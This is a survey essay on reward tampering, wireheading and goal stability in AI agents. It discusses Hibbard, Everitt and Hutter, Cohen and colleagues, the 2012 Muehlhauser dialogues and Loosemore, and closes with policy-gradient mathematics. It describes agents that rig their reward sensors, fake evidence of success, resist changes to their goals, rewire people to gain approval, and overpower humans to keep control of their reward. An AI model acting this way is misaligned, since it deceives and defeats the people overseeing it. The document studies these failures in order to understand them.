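Hibbard argued for the proposal with two small example environments, and the same reasoning applies to the park robot. Suppose the robot has seen 20 wrappers and could tell the chip to show a picture of a clean lawn. The goal-seeking agent would be satisfied with the picture. The model-based robot remembers seeing the wrappers and sending the program, so its model still describes a dirty park. If it can find only 3 wrappers with the fake picture blocking its view, it expects a score of −17. With the camera working normally, it expects to find 18 and score −2, so it leaves the chip alone.

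Everitt and Hutter compare this difference to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that offers its user the most pleasant delusions. A reward maximizer would plug itself in, while an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world would not.

The robot's protection depends on how accurate its model is. If the robot had never worked out what the chip does, it might notice that the lawn always looks clean after it sends a certain code, and infer that the code removes litter. It would then send the code because of a false belief about the park, even though its goal still concerned the park itself.

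Hibbard also argued that, under some common assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. Let $\pi_u$ be the best policy for the robot's present utility function $u$, and $\pi_{u'}$ the best policy for some replacement $u'$. By definition,

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi_u] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi_{u'}]$$

The robot compares the two futures using $u$, the goal it has when it decides. If keeping its goal would leave 2 wrappers in the park and becoming a chair stacker would leave 15, it compares −2 with −15 and declines the change. But the inequality permits ties, and it assumes that the change affects the world only through the robot's later actions. If an engineer promised to clear the entire park herself in exchange for the robot's consent, the robot should accept.

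Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, apply similar reasoning to reinforcement learners. Under their principle of "current-RF optimization", the agent evaluates its plans with the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. The principle does not stop the agent from feeding the function false information.

Hibbard's proposal makes it hard to specify what $u_0$ refers to. The designers must write $u_0$ before the robot has learned its model, so they can only describe what litter is like and hope that something in the finished model fits the description. Hibbard acknowledged that such descriptions are prior assumptions about the environment and that the approach will not work in every environment, but he expected it to work for agents that people design for the physical world. Everitt and Hutter add that if the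 model is a neural network, its designers may be unable to tell which part of it represents litter. They also note that some utility functions directly assign high utility to self-delusion. For instance, a $u_0$ could score the robot's picture of the lawn instead of the lawn itself.

### Learning a utility function from reward

Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning to combine the strengths of the earlier approaches. A person observes the state of the world and sends a reward equal to its true utility, which only she knows. The agent treats the reward as evidence about her utility function. Designers can still conveniently guide the agent with a reward button, but the agent's goal is defined on the state of the world rather than on the reward.

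Without a further restriction, this fails completely. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess program can move to a neutral position or lose, and it can also set its reward sensor to report any number. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the usual utility function, which gives losing a utility of −1, and 1/3 to one that gives losing +1. Both functions give the neutral position 0.

The program's best plan is to lose on purpose and set the sensor to +1. Only the function that favours losing is consistent with a reward of +1 in a lost position, so the program's credence in that function rises from 1/3 to 1. Under that updated belief, it has reached a state with utility 1, which is better than the 0 it would get from playing on.

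This result holds beyond the example. After the program receives a reward $r$ in state $s$, the only candidate utility functions left are those with $u(s) = r$. Its estimate of the utility therefore always equals the reward, and Everitt and Hutter prove that the unrestricted agent values every action exactly as a reward maximizer does. A machine built to learn what someone values, with candidate utility functions and credences, can still make the same choices as a machine built only to maximize reward.

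Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to make the agent predict each reward in two ways. One prediction is what the sensor will report, and the other is what the candidate utility functions imply. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that might result. When the program loses and rigs the sensor, it predicts a report of +1 with certainty, but the candidates give +1 a probability of only 1/3, so the action is off limits. For the actions that remain, the value simplifies to

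$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $C(u)$ is the agent's credence in $u$ before it acts. Moving to the neutral position is worth 0, while losing would be worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. The program plays on.

They tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, 7 possible rewards and 10 candidate utility functions. A reward maximizer always chose a state with a rigged sensor and received the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent recovered nearly correct credences from two states known to be free of delusion. Under most settings, none of the actions still available to it tampered with the sensor.

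The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences as an open problem. The restriction removes the incentive to fake rewards, but some fakes remain possible. For example, the program may fix its sensor at 0 in the neutral position, because all the candidates predict 0 there. Most importantly, designers must supply prior credences that match the agent's own predictions whenever the sensor works properly, and Everitt and Hutter could only sketch how to do this.

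### When the reward channel may be corrupt

A reward channel can also be faulty before the agent does anything to it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) imagines a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The paper's model gives each state an intended reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function turns the intended reward into the observed one. The paper measures an agent's regret, which is how much less intended reward the agent collects than the best possible agent would.

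If the corruption could be anything, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose a robot's sensor reports 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either the sensor works and the shower is good, or the sensor reverses every number and the kitchen is good. The robot gets the same readings in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it collects 90 units of intended reward over 100 steps in one case, it collects 10 in the other. The paper proves that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

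Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues then made the problem easier by assuming that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that the agent can never get trapped, and that good states are common. They compared a reward maximizer with an agent that aims at the intended reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence of it. In some environments, both still do almost as badly as possible. With 10 potentially corrupt states, each loses up to 0.9 per step.

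The reward maximizer fails because it goes wherever the observed reward is highest. The other agent also fails, because it cannot check whether the observed reward is accurate. After exploring, it settles on the state whose observed reward it considers the best sign of a high intended reward. But in another environment with identical observations, that state is one of the worst, and one that looks unpromising is the best. The agent's goal is by definition the intended reward, but in practice it ends up preferring a particular sensor reading, so an observer could easily mistake it for a reward maximizer.

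More evidence solves the problem in some cases. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its sensor is faulty. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues considered "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while in another, for example by hearing a story about robots in showers while it is in the kitchen. If at most $q$ states corrupt the feedback, the agent can identify the true reward by majority vote among reports from more than $2q$ states, so three are enough when one state is corrupt. The agent that aims at the intended reward then learns it in a finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero. This result relies on errors that depend on where the agent is, so the vote would fail if a person were wrong about showers wherever the robot asked her.

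### Why an advanced agent might settle on the reward itself

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, used the ambiguity in the evidence to make a prediction about advanced AI. They considered an agent that learns its goal from rewards and plans in an unfamiliar environment. A robot rewarded for clean lawns, for example, could explain its past rewards by supposing that clean lawns produce reward or that signals at the receiver do, since the two have so far always occurred together. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that no observation can refute the signal explanation, because every reward the robot has received arrived as a signal.

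The robot can, however, refute the other explanation by pressing the button itself. Suppose it expects 0.9 per step from clearing litter and has 1,000 steps left. By experimenting, it loses at most one step's reward, or 0.9. If the signal is what counts, the robot can then hold the button down and gain an extra 0.1 per step for the remaining 999 steps, or 99.9 in total. Even if it gives that explanation only a 1% chance, the expected gain is about 1.0, which is more than 0.9, so the experiment is worth trying. When the robot presses the button, the receiver registers 1, as it would for anyone who pressed it.

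Cohen and colleagues set out the assumptions behind this argument:

- The agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
- It has no strong built-in bias toward the explanation its designers intended.
- Experiments that separate the two explanations are cheap.
- With a rich enough set of actions, intervening in the reward is probably possible.
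- An advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it.

The last two assumptions extend the argument from a robot with a button to a threat to people. An agent that controls its reward would want to protect that control indefinitely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

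Some replies accept the reasoning and try to build an agent it doesn't apply to. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, where the agent cares only about the near future, and imitation learning, where it copies people. They also consider risk aversion, inverse reinforcement learning (inferring goals from human behaviour) and quantilization, where the agent picks at random from a set of good actions instead of taking the best. They have concerns about all of these approaches. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about quantilization, which they found can limit the damage when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

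Another reply is that an agent that has a hypothesis need not act on it. A person can work out that heroin would feel better than anything she has known and refuse it because it would change what she cares about. An AI that already cared about clean parks could refuse the button for the same reason. This is a good objection to applying the argument to every trained system, but it is weaker against the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, which doesn't already care about clean parks and uses its rewards to learn what to pursue. The dispute is therefore largely about whether training produces such agents.

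### Which goals a reward can express

Dewey held that reinforcement learning can define only one goal. This is compatible with Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes, although the two claims seem opposed. Sutton's hypothesis is about whether rewards can be assigned so that the desired behaviour maximizes their expected sum, assuming the agent receives them as assigned. Dewey was concerned with what an agent does when it can influence the rewards it receives.

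Even with a perfectly reliable button, some tasks are beyond a simple reward. David Abel and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the present state and action, and proved that no such reward can express certain tasks. Suppose the robot clears a north lawn and then a south lawn, each with a red and a blue bin. The person doesn't mind which colour it uses, provided that it uses the same colour on both lawns. Let $n_R, n_B, s_R$ and $s_B$ be the rewards for each choice. Both acceptable plans must beat both unacceptable ones, so their combined total must be larger:

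$$(n_R + s_R) + (n_B + s_B) \;>\; (n_R + s_B) + (n_B + s_R)$$

But the two sides contain the same four numbers, so they are equal. No choice of rewards works unless the robot's current state records which bin it used earlier.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences and require those preferences to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, plus one about time. The extra axiom implies that one can build up the utility of a history one experience at a time:

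$$u(e \cdot h) = r(e) + \gamma(e)\, u(h)$$

where $e \cdot h$ is the history that begins with experience $e$ and continues with $h$, and $\gamma(e)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. An earlier experience can shrink the difference between two continuations but never reverse it. The task with the bins breaks this rule, since using red on the north lawn makes red better on the south lawn, and using blue makes it worse.

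*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) compares these results. It classes the basic assumptions of Bowling and colleagues as semantic, separate from choices about how to calculate value, such as the usual method of summing discounted rewards. It observes that goals can be defined in many more ways when they don't have to depend only on the current state.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also exclude some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode only goals that make all outcomes comparable and commensurable. Suppose the person wants the robot never to risk a duckling's life to collect litter. She might set a reward of −1,000 for running over a duckling and +1 for each wrapper collected. A robot that maximizes expected reward will still accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of running over a duckling to collect one more wrapper, because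 the expected loss of 0.5 is less than the reward of 1. A larger penalty would lower the risk it accepts, but not to zero.

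## The written debate: how critics and defenders used the theory

The theory of universal agents assumes that every agent has a utility function. Some researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, doubted that a real AGI would have one. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then Executive Director of the Singularity Institute, debated this with Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel in published exchanges of messages. In a third exchange, Bill Hibbard accepted utility functions but disagreed with Muehlhauser about what was wrong with reward.

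### Goals that change with experience

*Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012) records a disagreement about whether designers could make an AGI safe by giving it the right goals. Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. He argued that the goals of such a machine change with experience because it derives new goals from old ones using its current beliefs. Those beliefs are incomplete and sometimes wrong, so the derived goals need not follow logically from the initial ones. They may conflict with each other, and the initial goals may not stay dominant.

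Suppose the litter robot starts with the single goal of a clean park. It notices that picnics leave litter, so it adopts a second goal of discouraging picnics and starts parking on the lawn where people hold them. A year later, most visitors take their rubbish home. With unlimited time, the robot would recheck its reason for discouraging picnics and drop that goal. A robot that can't recheck all its beliefs after every observation may keep blocking the lawn.

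Wang concluded that designers can control an AGI's goals only as far as they control its experience, and that in practice this control is incomplete. He expected a friendly AI to result mainly from education, and compared the demand for a safe design to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He didn't claim that education would guarantee safety either, because even a machine with agreeable goals could do damage out of ignorance in a new situation.

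This argument bears most directly on retention, one of the four meanings of a fixed goal. Wang did not dispute representation, because he thought designers could implant any goals they liked at the start. But his machine also lacks a fixed goal in the sense of definition, unlike Dewey's value learner. The value learner revises its judgments about litter and chairs, but its rule for scoring complete histories never changes. Wang's machine has fixed rules for forming goals, but those rules don't rank outcomes. One could still write a function that gives the highest score to whatever the machine does, as in Shah's construction.

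Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals would adapt, but he thought its final goals would tend to stay the same. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from altering them.

Bostrom's argument works only if the machine has final goals distinct from its other goals, foresees that a change would alter them, and uses them to decide whether to allow it. The result on self-modification by Everitt, Filan and colleagues requires similar conditions. Wang denies that the initial goals keep this special authority, and a machine short of knowledge and resources will often fail to foresee the change. The robot on the lawn never had to decide whether to replace its goal. As a reply to Wang, Bostrom's argument therefore assumes much of what Wang denied.

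It does establish the weaker claim that the goals that dominate at a given moment give a machine some reason to resist changes it can foresee. A robot that has come to dislike picnics might avoid a teacher who wants to change its mind. This complicates Wang's plan to educate machines, but it doesn't show that the initial goals survive.

Muehlhauser also argued that we can predict some of what a superintelligent machine will do from its final goal. If its only final goal is to play through the video game *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, he wrote, we can be fairly confident that it will. This example assumes a single final goal, and Wang doubted that a machine's design could secure one. Wang closed the discussion the next day without answering this argument, saying that both sides had made their beliefs clear.

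### Drifting without deciding

Goertzel, who was building an AGI system called OpenCog, thought goals could change for another reason. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he and Muehlhauser discussed a machine whose utility function is highest when every molecule is shaped like Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it unlikely that the machine would decide to change this function. Goertzel replied that a highly intelligent system in the real world might not be driven strictly by explicit goals, because pursuing them takes a lot of computation compared with other intelligent processes. He thought such a system would run partly on implicit processes and might naturally drift from some goals to others.

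The litter robot might, for example, save computation by following the same route every morning. The route passes a café, where the staff start giving it boxes to carry, and after a year it spends most of the day carrying them. The robot never compared carrying boxes with keeping the park clean. If its explicit goal is still stored somewhere, the robot still represents that goal but no longer uses it to choose what to do.

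Goertzel called his view a strong intuition and said he had no rigorous argument for it. He added that the Singularity Institute had none for the possibility of a superintelligence obsessed with Mickey Mouse, either. He also acknowledged a fixed goal might be possible in principle. He thought GOLEM, his own design for a self-modifying superintelligence, might plausibly keep its initial goals through successive modifications, but he didn't know whether anyone could ever build it.

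*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Goertzel answered with an "interdependency thesis," arguing that in practice a system's intelligence and its final goals depend on each other in subtle ways. He expected a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would very likely have this goal subverted and end up pursuing a less idiotic one. Muehlhauser said he remained confused about why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it.

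Like his reply to Wang, this reply addresses a machine that considers its goal and rejects it, which the porter robot doesn't do. But Goertzel needed to show more than drift, because he also predicted which way machines would drift. He roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if experience could modify its top-level goals. It's nearly true by definition that such systems avoid stupid goals, so the question is whether goals involving pi or Mickey Mouse are stupid in this sense. A reader of the dialogue pointed out that people already spend their working lives on pi, finding new algorithms and building custom supercomputers. This is good evidence that intelligence and an interest in pi can go together, although those people also have other goals.

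Goertzel's broadest objection was that describing a superhuman mind as optimizing something might not be useful at all. He compared such a description to a dog's view of a human as a power for eating and mating, which is accurate about some of our behaviour but misses most of the rest. The objection is hard to test without a superhuman mind to study. But Goertzel was right to judge the description by its usefulness, since we learn little about a system's goals from a utility function that doesn't help anyone predict what the system will do.

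### Whether results about AIXI carry over

Wang objected more directly to the mathematics, because AIXI has unlimited resources and so isn't intelligent by his definition. He also rejected any conclusion that depends on that type of system, telling Muehlhauser that it "will go with it". He considered descriptions of AIXI hardly relevant to his own system, NARS, or to most existing AGI projects.

Muehlhauser answered that his notion of AGI was broader than Wang's. He and Anna Salamon had defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to optimize the world according to one's preferences, which could cover both AIXI-like systems and systems with Wang's limits. But a result about one system doesn't necessarily hold for another that fits the same definition. Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box applies to an agent that chooses actions by the reward it expects them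 to bring. If NARS doesn't choose that way, the argument doesn't apply to it.

Limited resources alone don't block the argument, though. Suppose a robot can consider only ten plans and has a rough model of the park, but still ranks the plans by predicted reward. If one plan is to take the button and the model covers what would follow, the robot has much the same incentive as AIXI. It may fail to think of the plan, or misjudge it, but a larger computer would make both mistakes less likely. Wang's objection therefore succeeds for machines that don't rank plans by reward, but is much weaker for machines that rank them imperfectly.

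Goertzel admired Hutter's and Schmidhuber's efforts but didn't think they were very likely to produce a powerful real-world AGI. OpenCog nonetheless borrowed from the underlying theory. Its program-learning component favoured short programs, a preference inspired by Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI is based.

### Hibbard, Muehlhauser and the fault in reward

Hibbard's dispute with the Singularity Institute began earlier. In 2001 he had proposed AI that would be reinforced by human happiness, which it would recognize from people's faces, voices and body language. In a June 2006 email exchange, Yudkowsky argued that such a machine might fill its surroundings with tiny molecular smiley faces. He argued that the machine could easily tell these from human smiles but might still classify both as happiness, because the training examples don't contain the rule the trainers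 had in mind.

Hibbard replied that reinforcement learning is a formal statement of a problem, which many algorithms might solve, so Yudkowsky couldn't refute it by describing a primitive neural network. He asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning must lead to a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. Yudkowsky said that he thought it was inadequate for intelligence, but that he was talking about friendliness. Hibbard considered this inconsistent, because a machine that isn't intelligent is no threat, and one intelligent enough to rule the world would be able to tell a smiley face from a person.

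Hibbard was right that a powerful machine would know what people mean by "happiness". This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point, because a machine can know how people classify smiles without basing its choices on that classification. Hibbard answered that the machine would learn to agree with people if agreement reinforced its classifications. Yudkowsky had already warned that the machine might build tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" and count them as agreement. Five years before Ring and Orseau's paper, the two men were already arguing about a machine that manufactures its own evidence of success.

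By the time of the 2012 exchange, Hibbard had written *Model-based Utility Functions*, and the argument had changed. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) opens with whether a machine could learn human values. Hibbard pointed out that human values are part of the world, so AIXI's world model would include them. Muehlhauser answered that capability does not imply motivation. In terms of the four meanings, AIXI can represent in detail what people want and still choose reward.

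On 16 April Muehlhauser mentioned in passing that reinforcement learners aren't capable of having the goal of learning and maximizing human values. Hibbard asked on 20 April why Muehlhauser disparaged them when his own paper with Salamon called AIXI, a reinforcement learner, an important milestone. Hibbard thought the problem was that reinforcement learning is commonly restricted to utility functions whose values are rewards sent by the environment, and he didn't think real-world agents compute their utility that way. He cited the 2011 papers by Dewey and by Ring and Orseau as further evidence of problems with reinforcement learning, and said that utility functions without this restriction could avoid those problems.

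Muehlhauser replied the same day by quoting Dewey. He said he wasn't disparaging reinforcement learners, only claiming that they couldn't be given human-friendly goals. He argued that nobody could build a Friendly AI from one, or from any other existing architecture, so AI would by default be disastrous for humans.

Hibbard and Muehlhauser disagreed less than they seemed to. Hibbard explained that he had informally used "reinforcement learning" for any agent that maximizes discounted future utility, while Muehlhauser said he was using the narrower, traditional sense. Both thought that a reward maximizer in the narrower sense has one goal by definition, that this goal is bad, and that a better agent would value something other than reward. Neither concluded from the 2011 papers that learning machines have no fixed goal.

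Hibbard and Muehlhauser each claimed a little more than the papers support. Hibbard's remedy, removing the restriction to rewards, is too broad as he stated it, because Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives no reward and still has a reason to use the delusion box. The remedy helps only if the new utility function also depends on more than the agent's observations, as Hibbard's own model-based functions do. Muehlhauser's conclusion about reward maximizers follows from Dewey's argument, but his prediction of disaster by default requires further premises about which machines people will build, how powerful they will be, and whether anything trained with reward actually chooses reward.

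After this, the discussion was no longer about reward. Hibbard argued that any reasonable way of combining human preferences would give human extinction close to the lowest possible value. Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that terms like "human" are hard to specify exactly. Both assumed the machine would have a utility function and argued about what should go in it. In April, Wang had told Muehlhauser that the goals designers put into a machine might not stay dominant.

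### What the footnote concedes

Muehlhauser had stated his own position on reward learners in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper with Louie Helm. The remark there that reinforcement learners have only one goal comes from a footnote explaining what they mean by an advanced AI's "goal system". They exclude today's reinforcement learners for two reasons. The first, for which they cite Dewey, and Ring and Orseau, is that a reinforcement learner may hijack its own reward function. The second is that it may be unable to become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. They cite Dewey and Hibbard for the future systems they do have in mind, whose utility functions value states of affairs.

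This concedes a lot to the critics. If the argument about advanced goal systems excludes today's reinforcement learners, nobody can cite them to show that AGI will have the kind of utility function the argument requires. The argument depends on a design that nobody had built. Wang had made a similar objection to Muehlhauser, that the Singularity Institute's proposals relied on a highly speculative idea of what AGI would be.

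The footnote also helps the Friendly AI side. On its account, reinforcement learners have exactly one goal, reward, so pointing to them doesn't by itself show that learning machines lack a fixed goal. This claim about definition correctly describes AIXI, but calling reward the "only goal" of every existing reinforcement learner would require evidence about what those systems represent and choose, which neither 2011 paper provides.

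The footnote's second reason for excluding reward learners fits poorly with one of the papers it cites for the first. Ring and Orseau's optimal reward learner protects its own code in their special case. That agent is an idealization, so the second reason could still hold for the reinforcement learners of 2012, but it doesn't hold for reward learners in general.

A later footnote in the same paper goes further, saying that Dewey and Ring and Orseau argued that reinforcement learners cannot have goals about the state of the world. This is a fair reading of Dewey if "goal" means the agent's final standard for ranking outcomes. It would be wrong about intermediate goals, because a reward maximizer can put great weight on the state of the park for as long as its reward depends on it.

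### Loosemore's two charges

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, thought the Singularity Institute had the wrong kind of machine in mind. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) described what he called Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores knowledge as propositions with clear meanings, keeps a list of explicit goals, breaks them into subgoals, and maximizes an expected utility function. He blamed this architecture for the disaster scenarios, such as an AI that is told to make people happy and puts them all on dopamine drips.

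Loosemore's alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. In a litter-collecting robot that worked this way, a wrapper on the grass, a low battery, a child nearby and a frown from the park-keeper would all influence the plan at once, and the robot would settle on a compromise. If it calculated a utility at all, the number would not be pivotal. Loosemore counted about seven billion people as general intelligences of the swarm type and found none of the logical type.

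The count is less lopsided than it looks, because no swarm-type machine had general intelligence in 2014 either, and people can pursue one aim very stubbornly. But if he was right about how human minds work, the count still supports his narrower point that general intelligence doesn't require a single explicit utility function.

Loosemore also challenged the claim that a machine would retain its goal. He argued that a machine aware of its own fallibility would treat its programmers' protests as evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong, and that a badly designed one would most likely modify itself to become safe. This would be true of a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers intended, since their protests would help it judge whether it is succeeding. But a machine with the fixed goal of producing smiles could accept that its programmers never meant this and carry on. To make it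 stop, someone would have to make its choices depend on what the programmers intended.

Yudkowsky had considered adding such a check and warned that an AI might rewire its programmers' brains to get their approval. Loosemore asked why a machine that must check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. His objection succeeds if every plan needs approval before the machine begins, because the rewiring plan would need it too. But if the machine is instead trying to maximize approval, rewiring people is one way to get more of it.

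In a discussion about a year later, he made his first charge more bluntly, saying that he and a large community of people who build real AI systems considered a utility function with a stack of goals so unworkable that nobody would ever use it. He said every builder at the symposium where he presented the paper agreed. He acknowledged that most AGI researchers he knew hadn't reached the stage of designing a motivation system. The robot builders who needed one used planners with several goals, plus improvised machinery to check the plans. His informal survey is therefore reasonable evidence about practice at the time but weak evidence about what a finished AGI would contain.

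One reader objected that a program can have a utility function that no programmer wrote. Another accepted this as a technicality and gave the example of Google Maps, which could be described as getting more utility from shorter routes. Nobody worries that it will blackmail a president into building a road. The example illustrates the triviality problem, because the description fits the software's behaviour but the usual warnings about utility maximizers don't follow from it.

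His second charge was that defenders changed the subject. He made it in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an essay probably from about 2016 or 2017, since it refers to nearly 80 years of work since 1938 and a reply mentions the Go program AlphaGo. "Global" means that the reward signal controls the whole system's behaviour, not just a small circuit within it. Loosemore said programmers could easily stop an AI from seeking power as a means to its goals by adding a top-level goal that limits how far such instrumental goals may override the others. Whenever he proposed this, he wrote, defenders answered that the AI would have developed through reinforcement learning, so no programmer would be there to add the fix. He called this response universal and said Dewey had used it in conversation.

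A commenter called gjm looked for written examples of the assumption that dangerous AI would be a reinforcement learner and found none. He checked the Holden Karnofsky post that Loosemore had quoted, the mission statement and technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute's later name), every passage listed under "reinforcement learning" in the index of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a selection of LessWrong posts. Some mentioned reinforcement learning as a possible component or used it in toy models. Loosemore replied that people revealed the assumption when he pressed them in person, which readers could not check.

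The 2012 texts also count against the charge that every defender retreated, since Muehlhauser explicitly excluded reinforcement learners from his argument about advanced goal systems. A fairer version of the charge is that he told Hibbard AI would be disastrous by default because existing architectures, including reinforcement learners, can't take friendly goals, but said in the footnote that reinforcement learners may never become superintelligent. A defender can reasonably worry about both reward learners and future utility maximizers, but has to argue each case separately. The existence of reward learners doesn't show that anyone will build a system that maximizes utility over states of affairs, nor does the power of such an imagined system show that reward learners are dangerous.

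Loosemore argued in the essay that global reinforcement learning could never produce general intelligence. He traced the approach to the behaviourists' experiments, in which a rat presses a lever by chance, gets a food pellet, and presses more often. He said psychologists had to keep adding machinery to explain anything complicated, until the machinery provided the whole explanation and the reward became irrelevant. He predicted that the computing resources required would grow exponentially, from a hobbyist's circuit board for balancing a stick, to more processing power than the planet had for an artificial rat, to every molecule in the universe for Winnie the Pooh.

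Kaj Sotala replied that the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto defines reinforcement learning by the problem, so any method that solves the problem counts as reinforcement learning. Hibbard had told Yudkowsky the same thing in 2006. Loosemore considered this just another way of adding machinery. Another commenter suggested that reinforcement learning would be weak by itself but could be very strong on top of a system that had already learned rich abstractions from unlabelled data. Developers of large language models later combined the two in roughly this way, so Loosemore's forecast now looks wrong.

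His point about machinery has held up better. If most of a system's competence comes from parts that reward didn't build, we can infer little about what the system represents or chooses from the fact that it was trained with reward. Reward can still matter, though, because a small adjustment to a capable system can change what it uses its abilities for.

### Who cited the 2011 papers

None of the critics in these exchanges cites Ring and Orseau or Dewey to support the claim that learning machines lack a fixed goal. Hibbard is the only one who cites either paper, and he does so to argue for better utility functions. Wang and Goertzel mention neither in their dialogues with Muehlhauser. Loosemore's essay on global reinforcement learning refers to Dewey only as an opponent in conversation.

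The papers wouldn't have helped them much with that claim. Ring and Orseau's reward learner never changes its goal, so it is very different from Wang's machine. Loosemore even accepted the conditional result. He told a commenter that an AI running on crude reinforcement learning could feasibly rewire its sensors, and denied only that such an AI could become superintelligent.

The critics could, however, have used Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent against the Friendly AI programme's remedy of an explicit, stable goal. Wang had told Muehlhauser that fixed goals cannot fully determine the consequences of a system's actions, which also depend on its knowledge and resources. He could have cited the delusion box as a mathematical example of this, since the agent has a fixed goal and all the resources it could want but still leaves the litter on the grass.

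## Analysis of training: how reward changes a policy

Muehlhauser and Helm's footnote said that reinforcement learners have a single goal, reward. One way to check this is to follow how training uses a reward to calculate changes to a neural network. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the basic rule for policy-gradient training and named it REINFORCE.

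### One step of training

Suppose the robot takes action $a$ after history $h$, and a reward $r$ follows. The training algorithm then changes the network's parameters $\theta$, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small number that the trainer chooses. The baseline $b$ is usually an estimate of the expected reward, such as the average of recent rewards. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, points in the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of the action the robot just took. The parameters move in that direction if the reward was above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it was below.

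Say the robot sees a wrapper and can either drive towards it or wait. A single parameter $z$, called a logit, settles the odds, and the probability of driving is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. When $z$ is 0, the probability is 0.5. For a two-way choice like this one, the gradient for driving is one minus the probability of driving, which is also 0.5. The robot drives and the person presses the button. With a learning rate of 0.2, a reward of 1 and no baseline, the logit moves by

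$$0.2 \times 1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.1$$

and the probability of driving next time rises to about 0.525. The same calculation gives different steps for other rewards and baselines:

| Reward for driving | Baseline | Change in the logit | New probability of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.475 |

The reward sets the size of the step and, together with the baseline, its direction. The training algorithm uses the reward once and can then discard it. The reward is not an input to the policy, which computes its probabilities from the history $h$, in this robot a series of camera images. *Policy Gradient Methods* (Van Roy, 2025) describes the same arrangement for language models, where the policy's input is the text in the context window, its action is the next word or piece of a word, and the reward might be a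 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem. That 1 is not part of the model's input unless somebody also puts it in the text.

Individual steps are noisy, but Williams proved that their average points in a direction that increases expected reward. If driving always earns the robot 1 and waiting earns 0, the logit rises by 0.1 half the time and stays put half the time, for an average change of 0.05. The expected reward equals the probability of driving, and its slope with respect to the logit is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Multiplying this slope by the learning rate also gives 0.05. The algorithm follows the slope on average without calculating it or predicting what any action would earn.

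Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action taken leaves this average unchanged, but it can make training more stable. Van Roy simulated a choice between an action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.96 and another that gives the same reward with probability 0.94. Without a baseline, training was erratic because nearly every action taken was rewarded and so became more probable, whether or not it was the better one. With the running average as a baseline, the policy settled reliably on the better action.

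Recent methods add several components to REINFORCE. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists estimates of how much better an action was than expected, limits on how far one batch of data can shift the policy, and a penalty for moving away from the network that training started with. With that penalty, even the training algorithm no longer maximizes reward alone.

### A button the robot has never pressed

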